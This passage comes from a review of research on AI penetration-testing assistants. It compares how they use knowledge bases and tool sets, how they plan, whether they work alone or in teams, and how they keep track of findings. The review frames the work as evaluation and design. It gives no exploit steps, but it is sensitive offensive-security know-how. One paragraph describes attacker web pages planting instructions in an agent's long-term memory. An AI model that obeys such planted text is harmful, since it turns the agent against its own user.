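Several of these changes represent very few flags. LuaN1aoAgent's seven points, for instance, are one easy flag and one hard flag. Only Cruiser's gain is large enough to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs, and the cause is visible in its traces. Its knowledge base contained example passwords, and the model stuck to those when it tried to log in. As a result, it often failed to get past the login page to the weakness behind it. Without the examples, it experimented more freely and found the right username and password.

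In other systems, the documents suggested the wrong weakness. On one easy challenge, CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition both retrieved material about flaws in login tokens, which was irrelevant to the solution. CTFSOLVER dropped the idea fairly quickly, but XBow-Competition pursued it for a long time. On a hard challenge, the material covered the right kind of flaw but not the obscure variant on the site. When the documented methods failed, the model gradually concluded that the site must have some other flaw.

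Models also seldom consulted the documents when searching was optional. LuaN1aoAgent completed a search in only 22 of its 44 runs, and searches made up at most 1.8% of its calls in any run. Cruiser completed one in nine runs. In many runs the model never read the knowledge base, so small changes in score are harder to attribute to it.

CTFSOLVER automatically runs its stored test scripts against every page it finds, rather than letting the model decide. This helped reliably on one challenge, involving a publicly known flaw in a specific program. Without the scripts, CTFSOLVER failed that challenge both times, and those two missed flags account for its entire four-point loss.

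A verified script for a known flaw is useful because the assistant can run it to check whether it works. General advice about attacks is riskier, since the model may keep relying on it when it doesn't fit the target. Tool documentation describes how to operate a tool and applies whatever the target's weakness is, which may be why it helped the original PentestGPT in the test by Deng and colleagues.

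### The HexStrike-AI study

In July 2026, Gerard, Zeghaider and Guo published the most direct study of how an assistant manages a large set of tools, *Determinants and Limits of LLM Security-Tool Orchestration*. They used HexStrike-AI, the MCP server that Debatty later found unreliable, which by their count offers more than 150 tools. They examined how much the results depend on the model and how much on the harness, and whether restricting the assistant to HexStrike-AI's own tools helps.

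The study used 86 challenges from picoCTF, an educational hacking competition, in seven categories and at three levels of difficulty. It ran each challenge under each of three tool-access regimes, which differed in the tools available to the assistant, and with each of three combinations of model and harness. The assistant solved the challenge in 55.4% of the 774 trials.

Two of the three combinations used the same DeepSeek model in different harnesses, and one solved 2.1 times as many challenges as the other. A score for "DeepSeek with HexStrike-AI" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also names the harness. *LLM security agents harness design and static vs dynamic challenges*, a smaller study, also concludes that a poorly designed harness prevents models from recovering after a failure. Gerard and colleagues showed the harness's effect for only one model and describe its extension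 to other models as a hypothesis.

They then diagnosed the failures, corrected existing tools, adjusted how the agent behaved, and added eleven new tools. When they re-ran the 345 failed trials, the assistant solved about 128 of them, raising the overall solve rate to 72.0%. The largest gains came on challenges of medium difficulty.

The main limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they tuned the fixes on the same challenges they used to measure the improvement. Repairing a tool that failed on a particular challenge will probably help the assistant on that challenge, but it doesn't show how much the assistant would improve on challenges the developer has never seen, let alone on a client's network. The challenges also all came from a single source. The 72.0% is best read as what the system can reach on familiar problems after careful repair.

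Re-running only the failures also favors the new version, because an unchanged assistant may succeed on a second try, while the trials it had already solved had no chance to fail. For the same reason, the significant improvement that Gerard and colleagues report for every combination adds little evidence. Their test compares how many results changed in each direction, and here results could change only from failure to success.

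The repeat-run check gives some idea of how much luck could matter. It ran 20 cases three times each, and all three runs agreed in 17 of them. If 3 in 20 of the 345 failures were similarly unstable, about 52 might have succeeded on a later attempt. That estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 cases, but it is well short of the 128 gained, so the fixes probably did help on these challenges.

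The researchers applied the repairs, the new behavior and the new tools together, so it's unclear from the experiment which changes mattered most. After examining the remaining failures, they attributed them to the model's reasoning or the test environment rather than to missing tools.

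## How it decides what to do next

After every result, the assistant has to decide whether to continue on the same path, try another or gather more information. A poor choice can waste the test even if the assistant has the right tools. On the practice server with three open ports, for example, it might spend hours on the website's login page and never look at the file-transfer service, which it could have logged into without a password.

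What the assistant does next depends partly on the model and partly on how the harness stores the plan. The five common ways of storing it differ mainly in what happens when an attack path fails.

### Reacting to results

In the simplest design, the model repeats an observe, think, act cycle with no separate plan. If a login attempt fails, the model reads the result and tries something else. Nothing outside the conversation records which options remain, so the model may repeat itself or drop a promising attempt halfway.

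*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its first port scan failed because the command lacked administrator rights. Instead of adding them, Claude Code wrote its own scanning scripts, which covered the first 100 ports, then the first 1,000, and only later the range that contained the vulnerable program. It then switched between half-finished attacks and got in after 26 steps. CheckMate, the researchers' own system, took three steps. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the contrast, so the usual gap is probably smaller.

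### Fixed phases

A developer can instead set the order of steps in advance. PentestAgent gathers information, then analyzes vulnerabilities, then exploits them, and never returns to an earlier phase. If the first phase misses a page on the website, the later phases will not examine it. VulnBot follows a similar sequence, which Peng and colleagues consider a major reason it scored only 27 out of 130 in their comparison of 15 systems.

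Some systems add a state machine, which is a set of rules for moving between phases. One of them has states for scanning, selecting a weakness, reconnaissance, exploitation and checking the result. When an attack fails, the rules can send the assistant back to an earlier state. This suits penetration testing better than a one-way sequence, because gaining access to one machine often means starting reconnaissance again from there. But the assistant can only go back in ways the designer allowed.

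### Task trees and task graphs

A task tree starts from the target and splits into possible lines of attack, which split again into smaller tasks. The original PentestGPT introduced this structure to penetration testing. The assistant marks each task as completed, pending or failed. When a task fails, the assistant goes back to where the tree branched and picks another, so it doesn't have to work out its options again.

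However, branches do not easily share information. If the assistant finds a username while exploring the file-transfer service, nothing in the tree connects it to the login page on another branch. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) adds that a tree is poorly suited to tasks that run in parallel or lead back to an earlier step. In the original PentestGPT, the tree is text that the model rewrites, so the model can damage the plan while updating it.

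In a task graph, a task can depend on several others anywhere in the plan. The login attempt can then use the username directly. When a task fails, the planner adds new tasks or changes the connections, and work that doesn't depend on the failed task can continue. LuaN1aoAgent keeps a second graph that records its key findings and how they relate. After a failure, one component looks for the cause in that graph, and another revises the tasks. If the agent stores an invented finding, every later decision that relies on it can be wrong.

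*Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) introduces Intentest, which uses a graph of the assistant's intentions to keep each step connected to the ones that led to it. The paper reports more successes in fewer rounds of exploration.

A system's planning structure doesn't predict its score. In the 15-system comparison, LuaN1aoAgent and VulnBot both use graphs, but they scored 83 and 27. The automated version of PentestGPT uses a tree and scored 18, the lowest. CTFSOLVER uses neither and had the highest score, 88. These results fit poorly with the conclusion of *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* that explicit planning structures consistently improve task completion.

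A likely reason is that the quality of a plan is limited by the information behind it. Peng and colleagues found that parts of the newmapta system write a plan before learning much about the target. The resulting plan (gather information, identify a weakness, exploit it) would fit any website. CHYing runs a fixed reconnaissance script first, but it doesn't look for hidden pages, so the planner plans around the address it started with.

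### Classical planning

In classical planning, a method older than language models, a developer describes each action by its preconditions, which must be true before it can run, and its effects, which become true afterwards. For example, looking up a program's known flaws has the precondition that the assistant knows the program's name, and scanning has the effect of identifying the program. Planning software can therefore work out that the scan comes first without using a language model.

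The traditional method assumes that every action's effects are known in advance, but a port scan's results are unknown until it finishes. In CheckMate, Wang and colleagues mark such effects as undetermined. The software lists every action whose preconditions hold, a language model picks the best one, and an agent carries it out. The model then translates the output into facts the software can use to plan again.

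When a path fails, the assistant tries another possible action from the list and doesn't repeat what it has already done. It reports failure only after trying every available action that the developers described.

Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on a benchmark of 120 practice applications with known flaws. It gained a working command session with a user's privileges in 88% of its attempts, and they reported that it improved on Claude Code's success rate by more than 20%. On 20 tasks that both systems could complete, CheckMate averaged $0.68 and 7.75 minutes, less than half of Claude Code's cost and time. When the researchers ran each task three times, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code failed at least once on a quarter of the tasks.

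CheckMate's designers ran these tests. Besides planning, CheckMate benefits from actions that come with prepared commands for specialized tools, so the agent has less to work out. To partly separate the two advantages, the designers gave Claude Code extra help. Keeping a structured plan in a file lowered its median cost from $1.43 to $1.11, while a searchable database of security tools lowered it to $0.86, compared with $0.56 for CheckMate. But the plan saved more time than the database, so both probably contribute.

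Each practice target also contained only one vulnerable application. Wang and colleagues note that such targets may offer no way to take over a second machine, which is where a long plan would matter most.

### The 200 failed runs

In a February 2026 analysis of 200 failed runs by Deng and colleagues, two researchers classified each run independently and then settled their disagreements. In some runs, the assistant described the right approach but could not carry it out. In others, it had already used the necessary tools successfully but then managed the search badly.

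Overall, 42% of the failures came from missing tools or knowledge and 58% from planning and lost information, but the split depended on task length. Better tools would have resolved 68% of the failures on web challenges that take one to three steps, but 21% of those on a practice Windows network, where an attack takes five to ten steps across several machines.

The overall figure of 58% therefore depends on the mix of targets in the sample. The change with length is more informative, because it means that a high score on short web challenges is weak evidence that an assistant could work through a company's network.

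Deng and colleagues divide the 58% into four patterns. In 18%, the assistant lost track of information it needed later, such as a password it had found early on. In another 12%, it completed individual stages but failed to join them into a full attack. The other two patterns are opposite errors of judgment.

Premature commitment, at 16%, means pursuing one line of attack in depth before looking properly at the alternatives, and so missing an easier way in. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) found a related habit in the original PentestGPT running on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In all three failed runs reviewed, the model kept varying a tactic that wasn't working. In one, the password was the name of a file the model had already found, but it mistook the file's contents for the password and spent about ten rounds guessing at the login.

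Endless reconnaissance, at 12%, means gathering information without acting on it. Deng and colleagues, who call it an imbalance between exploration and exploitation, studied GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, but the problem has also appeared with a newer model. Lovelace and colleagues ran a newer, autonomous version of PentestGPT with Claude Opus 5 on a long practice target called Enigma. In each of three runs, the assistant used up its limit of 60 decisions without gaining any access. It created 56 to 59 tasks per run, nearly all for listing or testing parts of the target. Two of the runs had no exploitation task on record.

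In those runs, the assistant kept dividing the same two parts of the target into smaller questions. No two tasks had the same objective, so it was not redoing work it had forgotten. The same software, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had succeeded in every counted run on three shorter targets, although those have public solutions that the model may have seen in training. Three runs on one long target are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a recent model can still get stuck this way.

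Planning failures can be hard to distinguish from tool failures. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which the model found a way around a website's input filter, then abandoned it and searched the site's images and icons for the flag. They call this "scholar-like enumeration" and treat it as a loss of focus. But they also report that their agents had no browser, which attacks of that type require, so the model could not have finished the attack however well it planned.

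### Estimating how hard a path is

Deng and colleagues trace the planning failures to assistants' inability to tell, during a test, whether a path needs three more steps or thirty. As a result, assistants don't know when to give up or when they have enough information to attack. A human tester takes five failed exploits as a reason to try something else.

PentestGPT v2 therefore estimates the difficulty of each path from four signals:

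- how many steps probably remain before the goal
- how strong the evidence is, from a guess based on common patterns to a password that has worked
- how much of the model's context window is already full
- how often attempts on this path have succeeded so far

The software combines the signals into a single score and stores it in a task tree. If a path looks hard, the assistant gathers more information before committing to it. If it looks easy, the assistant attacks. For paths in between, the model uses the signals to choose between the two. The software drops a path that stays hard after repeated attempts, but can reopen it if the assistant later finds a password that might help.

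The model estimates how many steps remain, but models are not good at estimating this. In a pilot study of 50 runs, GPT-4o's estimates were wrong by 4.2 steps on average, a large error when an attack takes five to ten steps. GPT-4o was better at ranking paths from shorter to longer (the correlation with the true order was 0.71), so PentestGPT v2 uses the estimates only to compare paths.

On a practice machine called Falafel, both the original PentestGPT and PentestGPT v2 extracted scrambled passwords from the database. The original failed 47 times to crack them and never changed its approach. In v2, the repeated failures raised the difficulty score, so the assistant looked for another way past the login and found one. Across 13 practice machines, the original followed a path for an average of 12.4 steps before switching, compared with 5.1 for v2.

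Giving up sooner can also be a mistake. PentestGPT v2 failed on a machine called PlayerTwo, which used a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The assistant identified the right service but dropped it after a few failed attempts. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't distinguish a difficult but workable path from one that requires a new idea. A real client's own software may also lack public documentation.

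They state that adding difficulty estimates to assistants reduced planning failures from 58% to 27% and left tool failures unchanged. This would be the most direct evidence for their diagnosis, but they give the figures only in the introduction and don't describe the experiment behind them. If both percentages are shares of the original failures, then 69 of every 100 failures remained, and about 39% of those were planning failures.

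### PentestGPT v2's scores

PentestGPT v2's designers evaluated it themselves. With Claude Opus 4.5 in its extended-reasoning mode, the system solved 91% of the 104 XBOW web challenges in its best of three trials and 89% on average. No older system solved more than 61%. PentestGPT v2 also took full control of 12 of 13 practice machines, compared with nine for the best older system. On the Windows network, it took full control of four of the five machines, while no older system took more than two.

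All the systems used the same models, but the older ones kept their original ways of running tools and their default settings. The gap therefore combines better tools, such as typed interfaces, with better planning. The same part-by-part test that measured the tool layer, on GPT-5.2, helps to separate them:

| Version | Web challenges solved | Machines controlled (of 13) | Network machines controlled (of 5) |
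|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Plus difficulty-guided planning | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Plus external memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Planning helped on all three sets, although the gain on the five-machine network was only one machine. The planning step added the tree search and the difficulty score together, but a separate check on 30 runs with GPT-4o gives some idea of how much the score helps. The assistant completed 73.8% of subtasks with the chosen setting and 68.4% when the search ignored difficulty in choosing a branch. Giving difficulty too much weight also lowered the figure, to 69.8%. Deng and colleagues chose the setting using those same runs, so the benefit elsewhere may be smaller.

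The 13 practice machines have public solutions, which may have inflated every system's results. A live competition on Hack The Box between May and August 2025 was a better test in that respect, because nobody could publish solutions until it ended. PentestGPT v2, running on Claude Opus 4.1, solved 10 of 13 new machines and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. It solved all eight easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two rated "insane".

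### One agent or a team

A single agent plans, runs tools and reads the results within one conversation. A team divides the work among several copies of a model, each with its own role and context window. Typically, a planner sets tasks, an executor carries them out, and sometimes a third component reviews the results. This division is meant to give each copy less to keep track of, but some information gets lost as it passes between them.

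Three of the 13 specialized systems in the comparison by Peng and colleagues worked as single agents in practice, and all three finished in the top six. The two baselines, Claude Code and Kimi CLI, were also single agents. They scored 69 and 72, and both outscored nine of the specialized systems. The table lists the eight highest scorers, all running on DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2.

| System | Design | Easy (of 36) | Medium (of 54) | Hard (of 40) | Total (of 130) |
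|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Team | 36 | 42 | 10 | 88 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | Team | 26 | 42 | 15 | 83 |
| XBow-Competition | Single agent | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 |
| SickHackShark | Team | 28 | 39 | 10 | 77 |
| Kimi CLI | Coding agent | 34 | 33 | 5 | 72 |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 28 | 36 | 5 | 69 |
| Tinyctfer | Single agent | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 |
| CyberStrikeAI | Single agent | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 |

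Peng and colleagues conclude that single agents match or beat teams on most easy and medium challenges. This holds for the easy challenges, but for the medium ones it holds only on average, because the weaker teams did badly. The three best teams scored 39 to 42 on medium challenges, higher than any of the single agents.

Two of the specialized systems run on top of these coding agents. XBow-Competition scored five points more than Kimi CLI alone, and Tinyctfer scored one point less than Claude Code alone. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

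The traces suggest that poor coordination held back the weaker teams. H-Pentest's three planning components sometimes gave the executor conflicting advice. CHYing's planner proposed two approaches at a time, but the agent in charge usually tried only the higher-priority one. After each action, Cruiser's reviewer suggested the next four steps. The executor followed only the first, and the unused suggestions piled up in its context window.

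CTFSOLVER largely avoids these problems because its agents rarely need to communicate. One agent explores the website and lists suspected weaknesses. Several others then test different weaknesses at the same time, and when one finds the flag, the rest can stop. Peng and colleagues describe this stage as closer to several single agents running in parallel than to a team.

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared a single-agent design with four team designs, using the same prompts and tools. The 600 runs covered 20 small targets, each with one known weakness, and used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2. The single agent found and confirmed the weakness in 50.8% of its runs. Three agents that worked separately and in parallel, with software keeping the best result, did so in 64.2%. A team led by a central planner did so in 36.7%.

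The three separate agents cost about three times as much per run as the single agent, and they never exchanged information. Their advantage is roughly the same as running a single agent three times and keeping the best attempt. It was 20 points when the agents could not see the target's source code, as is usual in a penetration test, and 6.7 points when they could.

In the central-planner design, the planner listed possible weaknesses, but the team tested only the one at the top. The single agent worked down its whole list. The team's design forced it to commit too early, so the planner's low score is not evidence against planning in general either.

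### Whether planners help

In May 2026, Bouchari and colleagues reported the seemingly opposite result that agents with a planner work more systematically. They built three versions of one assistant on GPT-5 and tested each on 30 of the XBOW web challenges, with three attempts per challenge. The first version had only an executor. The second added an evaluator, which could block a proposed action and ask for a better one. The third also had a planner, which explored the site first and gave the executor and evaluator a written plan.

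| Version | Solved at least once (of 30) | Solved all three times | Successful runs (of 90) | Average steps | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 | 12 | 45 | 31.6 | $0.90 |
| With evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 | 28.8 | $0.64 |
| With evaluator and planner | 19 | 16 | 53 | 24.1 | $0.59 |

The planner and evaluator made the assistant cheaper and more reliable, but they did not help it solve anything it couldn't solve before. They also made it slower, at about 15 minutes per run instead of under six. Part of the saving came from failed runs, where the version with a planner tended to stop at around 40 steps, while the executor alone often ran to the 50-step limit.

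Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.5, also solved 19 of the 30 challenges. The tie overstates how well the purpose-built assistant did by comparison, because Claude Code had one attempt at each challenge and the others had three. The version with a planner averaged fewer than 18 successes per round of 30. But Claude Code used more steps and cost about twice as much, and because the models differed, neither result can be credited to design alone.

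These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bouchari and colleagues added a planner to one assistant and kept the model the same, so they measured what a planner contributes when the parts work together. Peng and colleagues compared finished systems by different developers, so their results also reflect those systems' faults. The evaluator added five successes in 90 runs and the planner three more. Conflicting advice and lost information could easily cancel gains of that size in a badly coordinated team. Planning also doesn't require a team of agents. CheckMate leaves much of it to conventional software, and PentestGPT v2's designers describe it as a single agent.

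In both studies, coding agents did about as well as most purpose-built systems. Bouchari and colleagues found that changing the model made a bigger difference than any planner or evaluator. Their lone executor solved 19 challenges, but only nine when they ran it on the older GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues found that the harness can matter as much as the model. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest existing system they tested, but when they replaced either the harness or the model, it could no longer pinpoint an exploitable weakness on any target.

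All of this evidence on teams comes from short tasks, such as web challenges with one flag or small programs with one weakness. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a survey, says that teams are much better than single agents at breaking down a task and reasoning over a long sequence of steps, but these tasks are too short to show whether that is true. A fair test would give the same model a whole network to attack, once as a single agent and once as a team, with the same tools and budget.

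## How it keeps track of what it has found

On the practice server with three open ports, an assistant might find a username in a public file during its first few steps but not need it until it reaches a login page forty steps later. If it has lost the username by then, it may search for it again, guess, or abandon the login page. Peng and colleagues note that in penetration tests, a detail from reconnaissance often becomes useful only dozens of steps later.

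The earliest assistants relied on their users to remember what had been found. *AWE* (2026), which describes an assistant for testing websites, points out that PentestGPT's users kept track of the test themselves. Many later systems run without a person but keep no lasting record of whether they are logged in, how the site filters input, or which attacks they have already tried.

### The cost of a growing history

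A language model keeps no state between calls. The simplest harness therefore resends the whole conversation at every turn, including all earlier tool output, so each turn uses more input tokens than the one before.

Peng and colleagues illustrate this with simple numbers. Early in a test, two consecutive rounds might take in 10,000 and 11,000 tokens, for a total of 21,000. Later, two rounds might take in 40,000 and 41,000, for a total of 81,000. The second pair uses almost four times as many tokens, though the assistant may have done no more work. If the history grew by 1,000 tokens every round, the 32 rounds from the first of these to the last would take in about 816,000 tokens, even though the history would reach only 41,000.

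The traces from the 15-system comparison show the same pattern. On medium challenges, Tinyctfer and XBow-Competition called the model less often than LuaN1aoAgent and CTFSOLVER but used nearly as many tokens. Tinyctfer and XBow-Competition are single agents that carry their history along, while LuaN1aoAgent and CTFSOLVER give each component only the part of the test it is working on.

A low token count is not necessarily a good sign. CHYing and H-Pentest sent the model fairly short inputs, partly because they had thrown away information they needed later.

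Even when the whole history fits in the context window, models tend to overlook material in the middle, a weakness researchers call "lost in the middle". In a long test, an early finding ends up there, surrounded by page source and scan results. If the model misses a fact, it draws conclusions without it, and those conclusions become part of the history too, so the effects can build up. Noumi and colleagues, who operate a testing platform called Inspectra, consider the loss of evidence in long sessions regular enough to describe with a rate.

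Developers have three main remedies: they can shorten the history, keep notes outside it, or store the facts in the plan.

### Summarizing the history

Some harnesses, such as the original PentestGPT, condense each tool's output as it arrives. Others wait until the history reaches a set length, then replace the older part with a model-written summary. Either way, the model has to select what to keep before anyone knows what the test will need.

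H-Pentest summarizes its history once that history passes 6,400 tokens, which is less than SickHackShark's tool definitions alone take up. Many useful clues are still ambiguous that early. An odd error message, for example, might mean nothing or might be the first sign of a weakness, and a summary written before the assistant has investigated it will probably leave it out. Peng and colleagues consider this early summarizing an important reason why H-Pentest did badly on anything but easy challenges.

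People who read the traces could see H-Pentest losing information it had already found. The scores alone are weaker evidence of this. H-Pentest earned 24 of 36 points on easy challenges, 24 of 54 on medium ones and none on hard ones. CyberStrikeAI's scores fell in much the same way, from 28 to 27 to none, and its summarizer never ran during the comparison because no run was long enough to trigger it.

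CHYing shortens its history by keeping the latest ten messages and dropping the rest without summarizing them, so on complex challenges it repeated things it had already tried. Dropping messages takes little compute and can't introduce made-up details, but it relies on recent information being the most useful, which is often not the case in a penetration test.

A poor summary can be worse than none. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment with the EnIGMA system in which an overly simple summarizer lowered the success rate by 2.6%. The coding agents Claude Code and Kimi CLI handle this better by letting the history grow fairly long, starting to summarize well before the context window is full, and keeping the most recent exchanges in full. Most tests in the comparison ended before either agent had to summarize.

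CTFSOLVER gives its agents short, narrow tasks, so an agent's history rarely grows long enough to need a summary. This suits challenges where one agent can find and exploit the weakness alone, but it would work less well if the attack depended on combining what several agents had learned.

### Notes outside the history

An assistant can also save important findings as separate notes. The model calls a tool to write a note, and the harness stores it where later summaries can't alter it. The note is useful only if it gets back into the model's input at the right time.

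Tinyctfer's model often wrote notes, but Peng and colleagues found only two traces in which it read any. In one, it read them in the last round, mainly to sum up the test. In the other, the notes led it to keep trying the same unsuitable type of attack. Tinyctfer still scored 68 points out of 130, so most of the challenges it solved evidently didn't require the notes, though it would have been more likely to need them on a longer test.

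Other systems kept almost no notes. CHYing's developers wrote a tool for recording successful findings but never connected it to any of the agents. Cruiser has a component that looks for key information, but it runs only every sixth round and examines only the current message. If findings were equally likely in every round, about five out of six would appear in rounds it doesn't check.

SickHackShark's harness adds the saved notes to the model's input at every round, so the model doesn't have to look them up. On one challenge that required exploiting several weaknesses in sequence, this kept an early discovery in the model's input until the assistant could combine it with later ones and capture the flag. Only about one in six runs across the comparison completed that chain. SickHackShark was unusually expensive to run, in part because its model kept reading and writing long report files.

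Notes can also outlast a single stage or test. *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a system whose agents share a record of the current run and use a separate, persistent graph of accumulated knowledge in later rounds of planning. VulnBot and xOffense keep databases of past successes and search them for similar cases when they have to plan again.

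Attackers can tamper with an agent's long-term memory. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) mentions a study in which attacker-controlled web pages planted instructions in a web agent's long-term memory. The instructions carried over into later sessions and affected the agent's behavior on other sites. A penetration-testing assistant may be exposed to the same attack because it reads a lot of text from its target.

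### Facts stored in the plan

The third remedy attaches each finding to the task tree or graph that the assistant uses to choose its next step. The model then gets the findings whenever it consults the plan, without having to open a notebook. PentestGPT v2, for example, gives the model the full history of its current path and only short summaries of the others.

Peng and colleagues report that LuaN1aoAgent's graph of findings helped it on a hard challenge that required combining several discoveries. Yet it failed an easy challenge both times. After gaining higher privileges, it tended to keep trying for more access and did not use what it had learned from the site's home page during reconnaissance. The model focused on the unfinished tasks in its plan and neglected the results of the finished ones.

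*Staying on the Attack Path* introduces Intentest, a system with stricter rules. The assistant can add a finding to the graph as a fact only after verifying it by running something, and nothing can change the fact afterwards. Every new line of exploration has to start from one or more of these facts. These rules are meant to prevent the model from acting on an invented finding or on instructions planted by the target. If a task runs out of time, the harness gives the model a little extra time to stop probing and record what it learned.

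Intentest's designers compared it with five other systems on 34 web challenges from past competitions, running all six on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Intentest solved 88.2% of the challenges, while VulnBot, the next best, solved 44.1%. The gap was widest on the harder challenges. Of the 12 hard ones, Intentest solved nine, VulnBot three and Claude Code none.

The designers credit the graph for Intentest's results, but they never tested Intentest without it. They removed only a module that searches past attacks for patterns resembling the current situation and recommends a next step. Without this module, Intentest solved the same challenges but needed an average of 11 rounds per success instead of seven. The evidence for the graph therefore comes from comparing Intentest with VulnBot and the others, which also differ from it in how they schedule tasks and recover from errors.

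Claude Code's result is particularly hard to interpret as a memory failure. Its instructions included permission to give up and a statement that not every challenge had an answer. On the hard challenges, it stopped after an average of about 20 of the 40 rounds allowed.

One of the paper's examples suggests that storing a fact is not enough. On a hard challenge, the assistant discovered early that the site was exposing its source code. The version without the recommendation module had the same kind of graph, but it didn't connect the discovery to its later steps and spent many rounds scanning pages that didn't have the weakness. The full version recognized the site as a modified open-source program, compared its code with the original and went straight to the part that differed.

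### Shared memory and four other aids

In November 2025, at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, Huang and colleagues presented an attempt to measure what shared memory and similar aids add. They started with three older systems that divide the work among components: AutoAttacker, PentestGPT and PenHeal. They rebuilt AutoAttacker and PenHeal from published descriptions. They then added five aids:

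- a shared memory that preserves the results of earlier tasks
- structured messages that carry one component's output to the next
- checks that block unnecessary or repeated tool calls
- planning that adapts after a partial failure
- real-time monitoring of changes on the network

The table shows the share of subtasks that each system completed at first and the percentage points that the researchers attribute to each aid.

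| | PenHeal | PentestGPT | AutoAttacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed at first | 52.1% | 41.2% | 25.9% |
| Shared memory | +4.2 | +13.7 | +12.3 |
| Messages | +11.8 | +16.2 | +15.6 |
| Tool-call checks | +6.6 | +12.9 | +14.1 |
| Adaptive planning | +20.3 | +11.0 | +27.1 |
| Monitoring | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On these figures, shared memory helped every system, but messages between components helped more. PenHeal gained the least from shared memory, perhaps because it already kept a persistent plan.

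The numbers should be treated with caution, however, because every column adds up to exactly 100%, which five separate experiments on three systems would be very unlikely to produce. The gains look more like each system's remaining failures divided among the five aids, or like successive steps that end when no failures remain. Either way, +13.7 does not mean that shared memory alone would add 13.7 points to PentestGPT. A true score of 100% would also mean that all three systems completed every subtask, including intercepting traffic between two machines, which all three originally failed to do.

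In their analysis of failures, Huang and colleagues attribute most looping and repetition to causes other than memory. They trace 68% to instructions without a stopping condition, 10% to the model's tendency to repeat familiar steps, and 22% to components not sharing information. Memory mattered more when assistants missed hints or failed to cover part of a task. The researchers trace half of those failures to information buried in long prompts. The percentages are rough because such causes are hard to confirm from a log, but they suggest that better memory would leave much of the repetition in place.

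### The review of 111 studies

Besides losing or ignoring information, an assistant can remember something that is wrong. Markovic describes a systematic review in which five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. They divided an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to keeping access after a break-in, and looked at what an assistant needs to complete them all.

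Researchers have found that assistants can often handle a single stage but lose track of machines, accounts, passwords, login sessions and routes through the network when they move to the next. One recurring error is relying on outdated information, such as an expired login session. Another is recording a fact in the wrong place. For example, an assistant might record the file server's password as the web server's. Attempts to use it there would then fail, and the assistant might wrongly conclude that the password was invalid.

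A longer context window would fix neither error, because the assistant still has the information. Sharing that information more widely can make things worse. The researchers found that assistants pass their errors on to other tools and to the agents they work with, and a graph that every component trusts would spread those errors easily. Verifying facts before storing them, as Intentest does, should catch some misfiled ones. But facts can become outdated after they are stored, so an assistant also has to recheck old facts before relying on them.

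According to the review, most failures in moving from one machine to another come from an outdated picture of the network. It concludes that an assistant's success depends on keeping its knowledge accurate and verified at each change of stage, and recommends recording where every password came from and when it expires. The proposed design draws on evidence from the studies, but nobody has tested it as a working system. The review's list of recurring errors also doesn't show how common each one is.

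Assistants can succeed at long attacks. Markovic reports that a research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 practice environments with several machines, while the best system it was compared with reached them in three. The difference is far too large to be luck. But as with Intentest, the comparison is between complete systems, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from better memory.

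### Small errors over many steps

*PentestEval* (2025) tested nine language models on the separate stages of a penetration test and on the whole process. Only 31% of end-to-end attempts succeeded, which the review cites as evidence that models can succeed at single stages and still fail to complete an attack. PentestGPT, PentestAgent and VulnBot showed similar limitations, and fully autonomous agents failed almost entirely.

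The models also did poorly on the individual stages, so some of the failed end-to-end runs probably came from failures within a stage rather than from information lost between stages. This weakens the 31% as evidence for the review's point. Dividing the work into modules improved every stage and the overall result.

Even good steps can add up to a poor result. Suppose an attack takes eight steps and the assistant succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one has no effect on the others, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times:

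0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%

Real steps are not independent. If eight steps each fail in 10% of runs, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. It is 20% if no run contains more than one failure, because the failures then spoil 80% of the runs. It is 90% if all the failures occur in the same 10% of runs.

Some failures cluster. A model that knows nothing about a particular program is likely to fail at several steps involving it, while on a familiar target it may get every step right. For a given average success rate per step, this clustering raises the share of complete successes above 43%.

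Errors that spread can have the opposite effect. A test of separate steps can give the assistant correct information at the start of each one, but in a real attack it has to use whatever it recorded earlier. If it files a password under the wrong machine in step two, steps five and seven may also fail. A 90% success rate measured on separate steps would then overstate how well the assistant does on the later steps of a real attack, and the overall success rate could fall below 43%.

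Assistants can also retry a failed step. If an assistant noticed every failure and had one more independent 90% chance at each step, each step would succeed 99% of the time and all eight would succeed about 92% of the time. However, the second attempt is independent only if the assistant changes whatever caused the first to fail, and trying the same misfiled password again will give the same result.

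## How far its reasons and findings can be trusted

An assistant tells its user why it chose a step and what the step showed. Either account can be wrong even when the other is right. On the practice server with three open ports, the assistant might give a sensible reason for examining the login page and then report a weakness that isn't there. It might also find a real weakness after giving a reason that had little to do with why it chose the step.

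### What an explanation looks like

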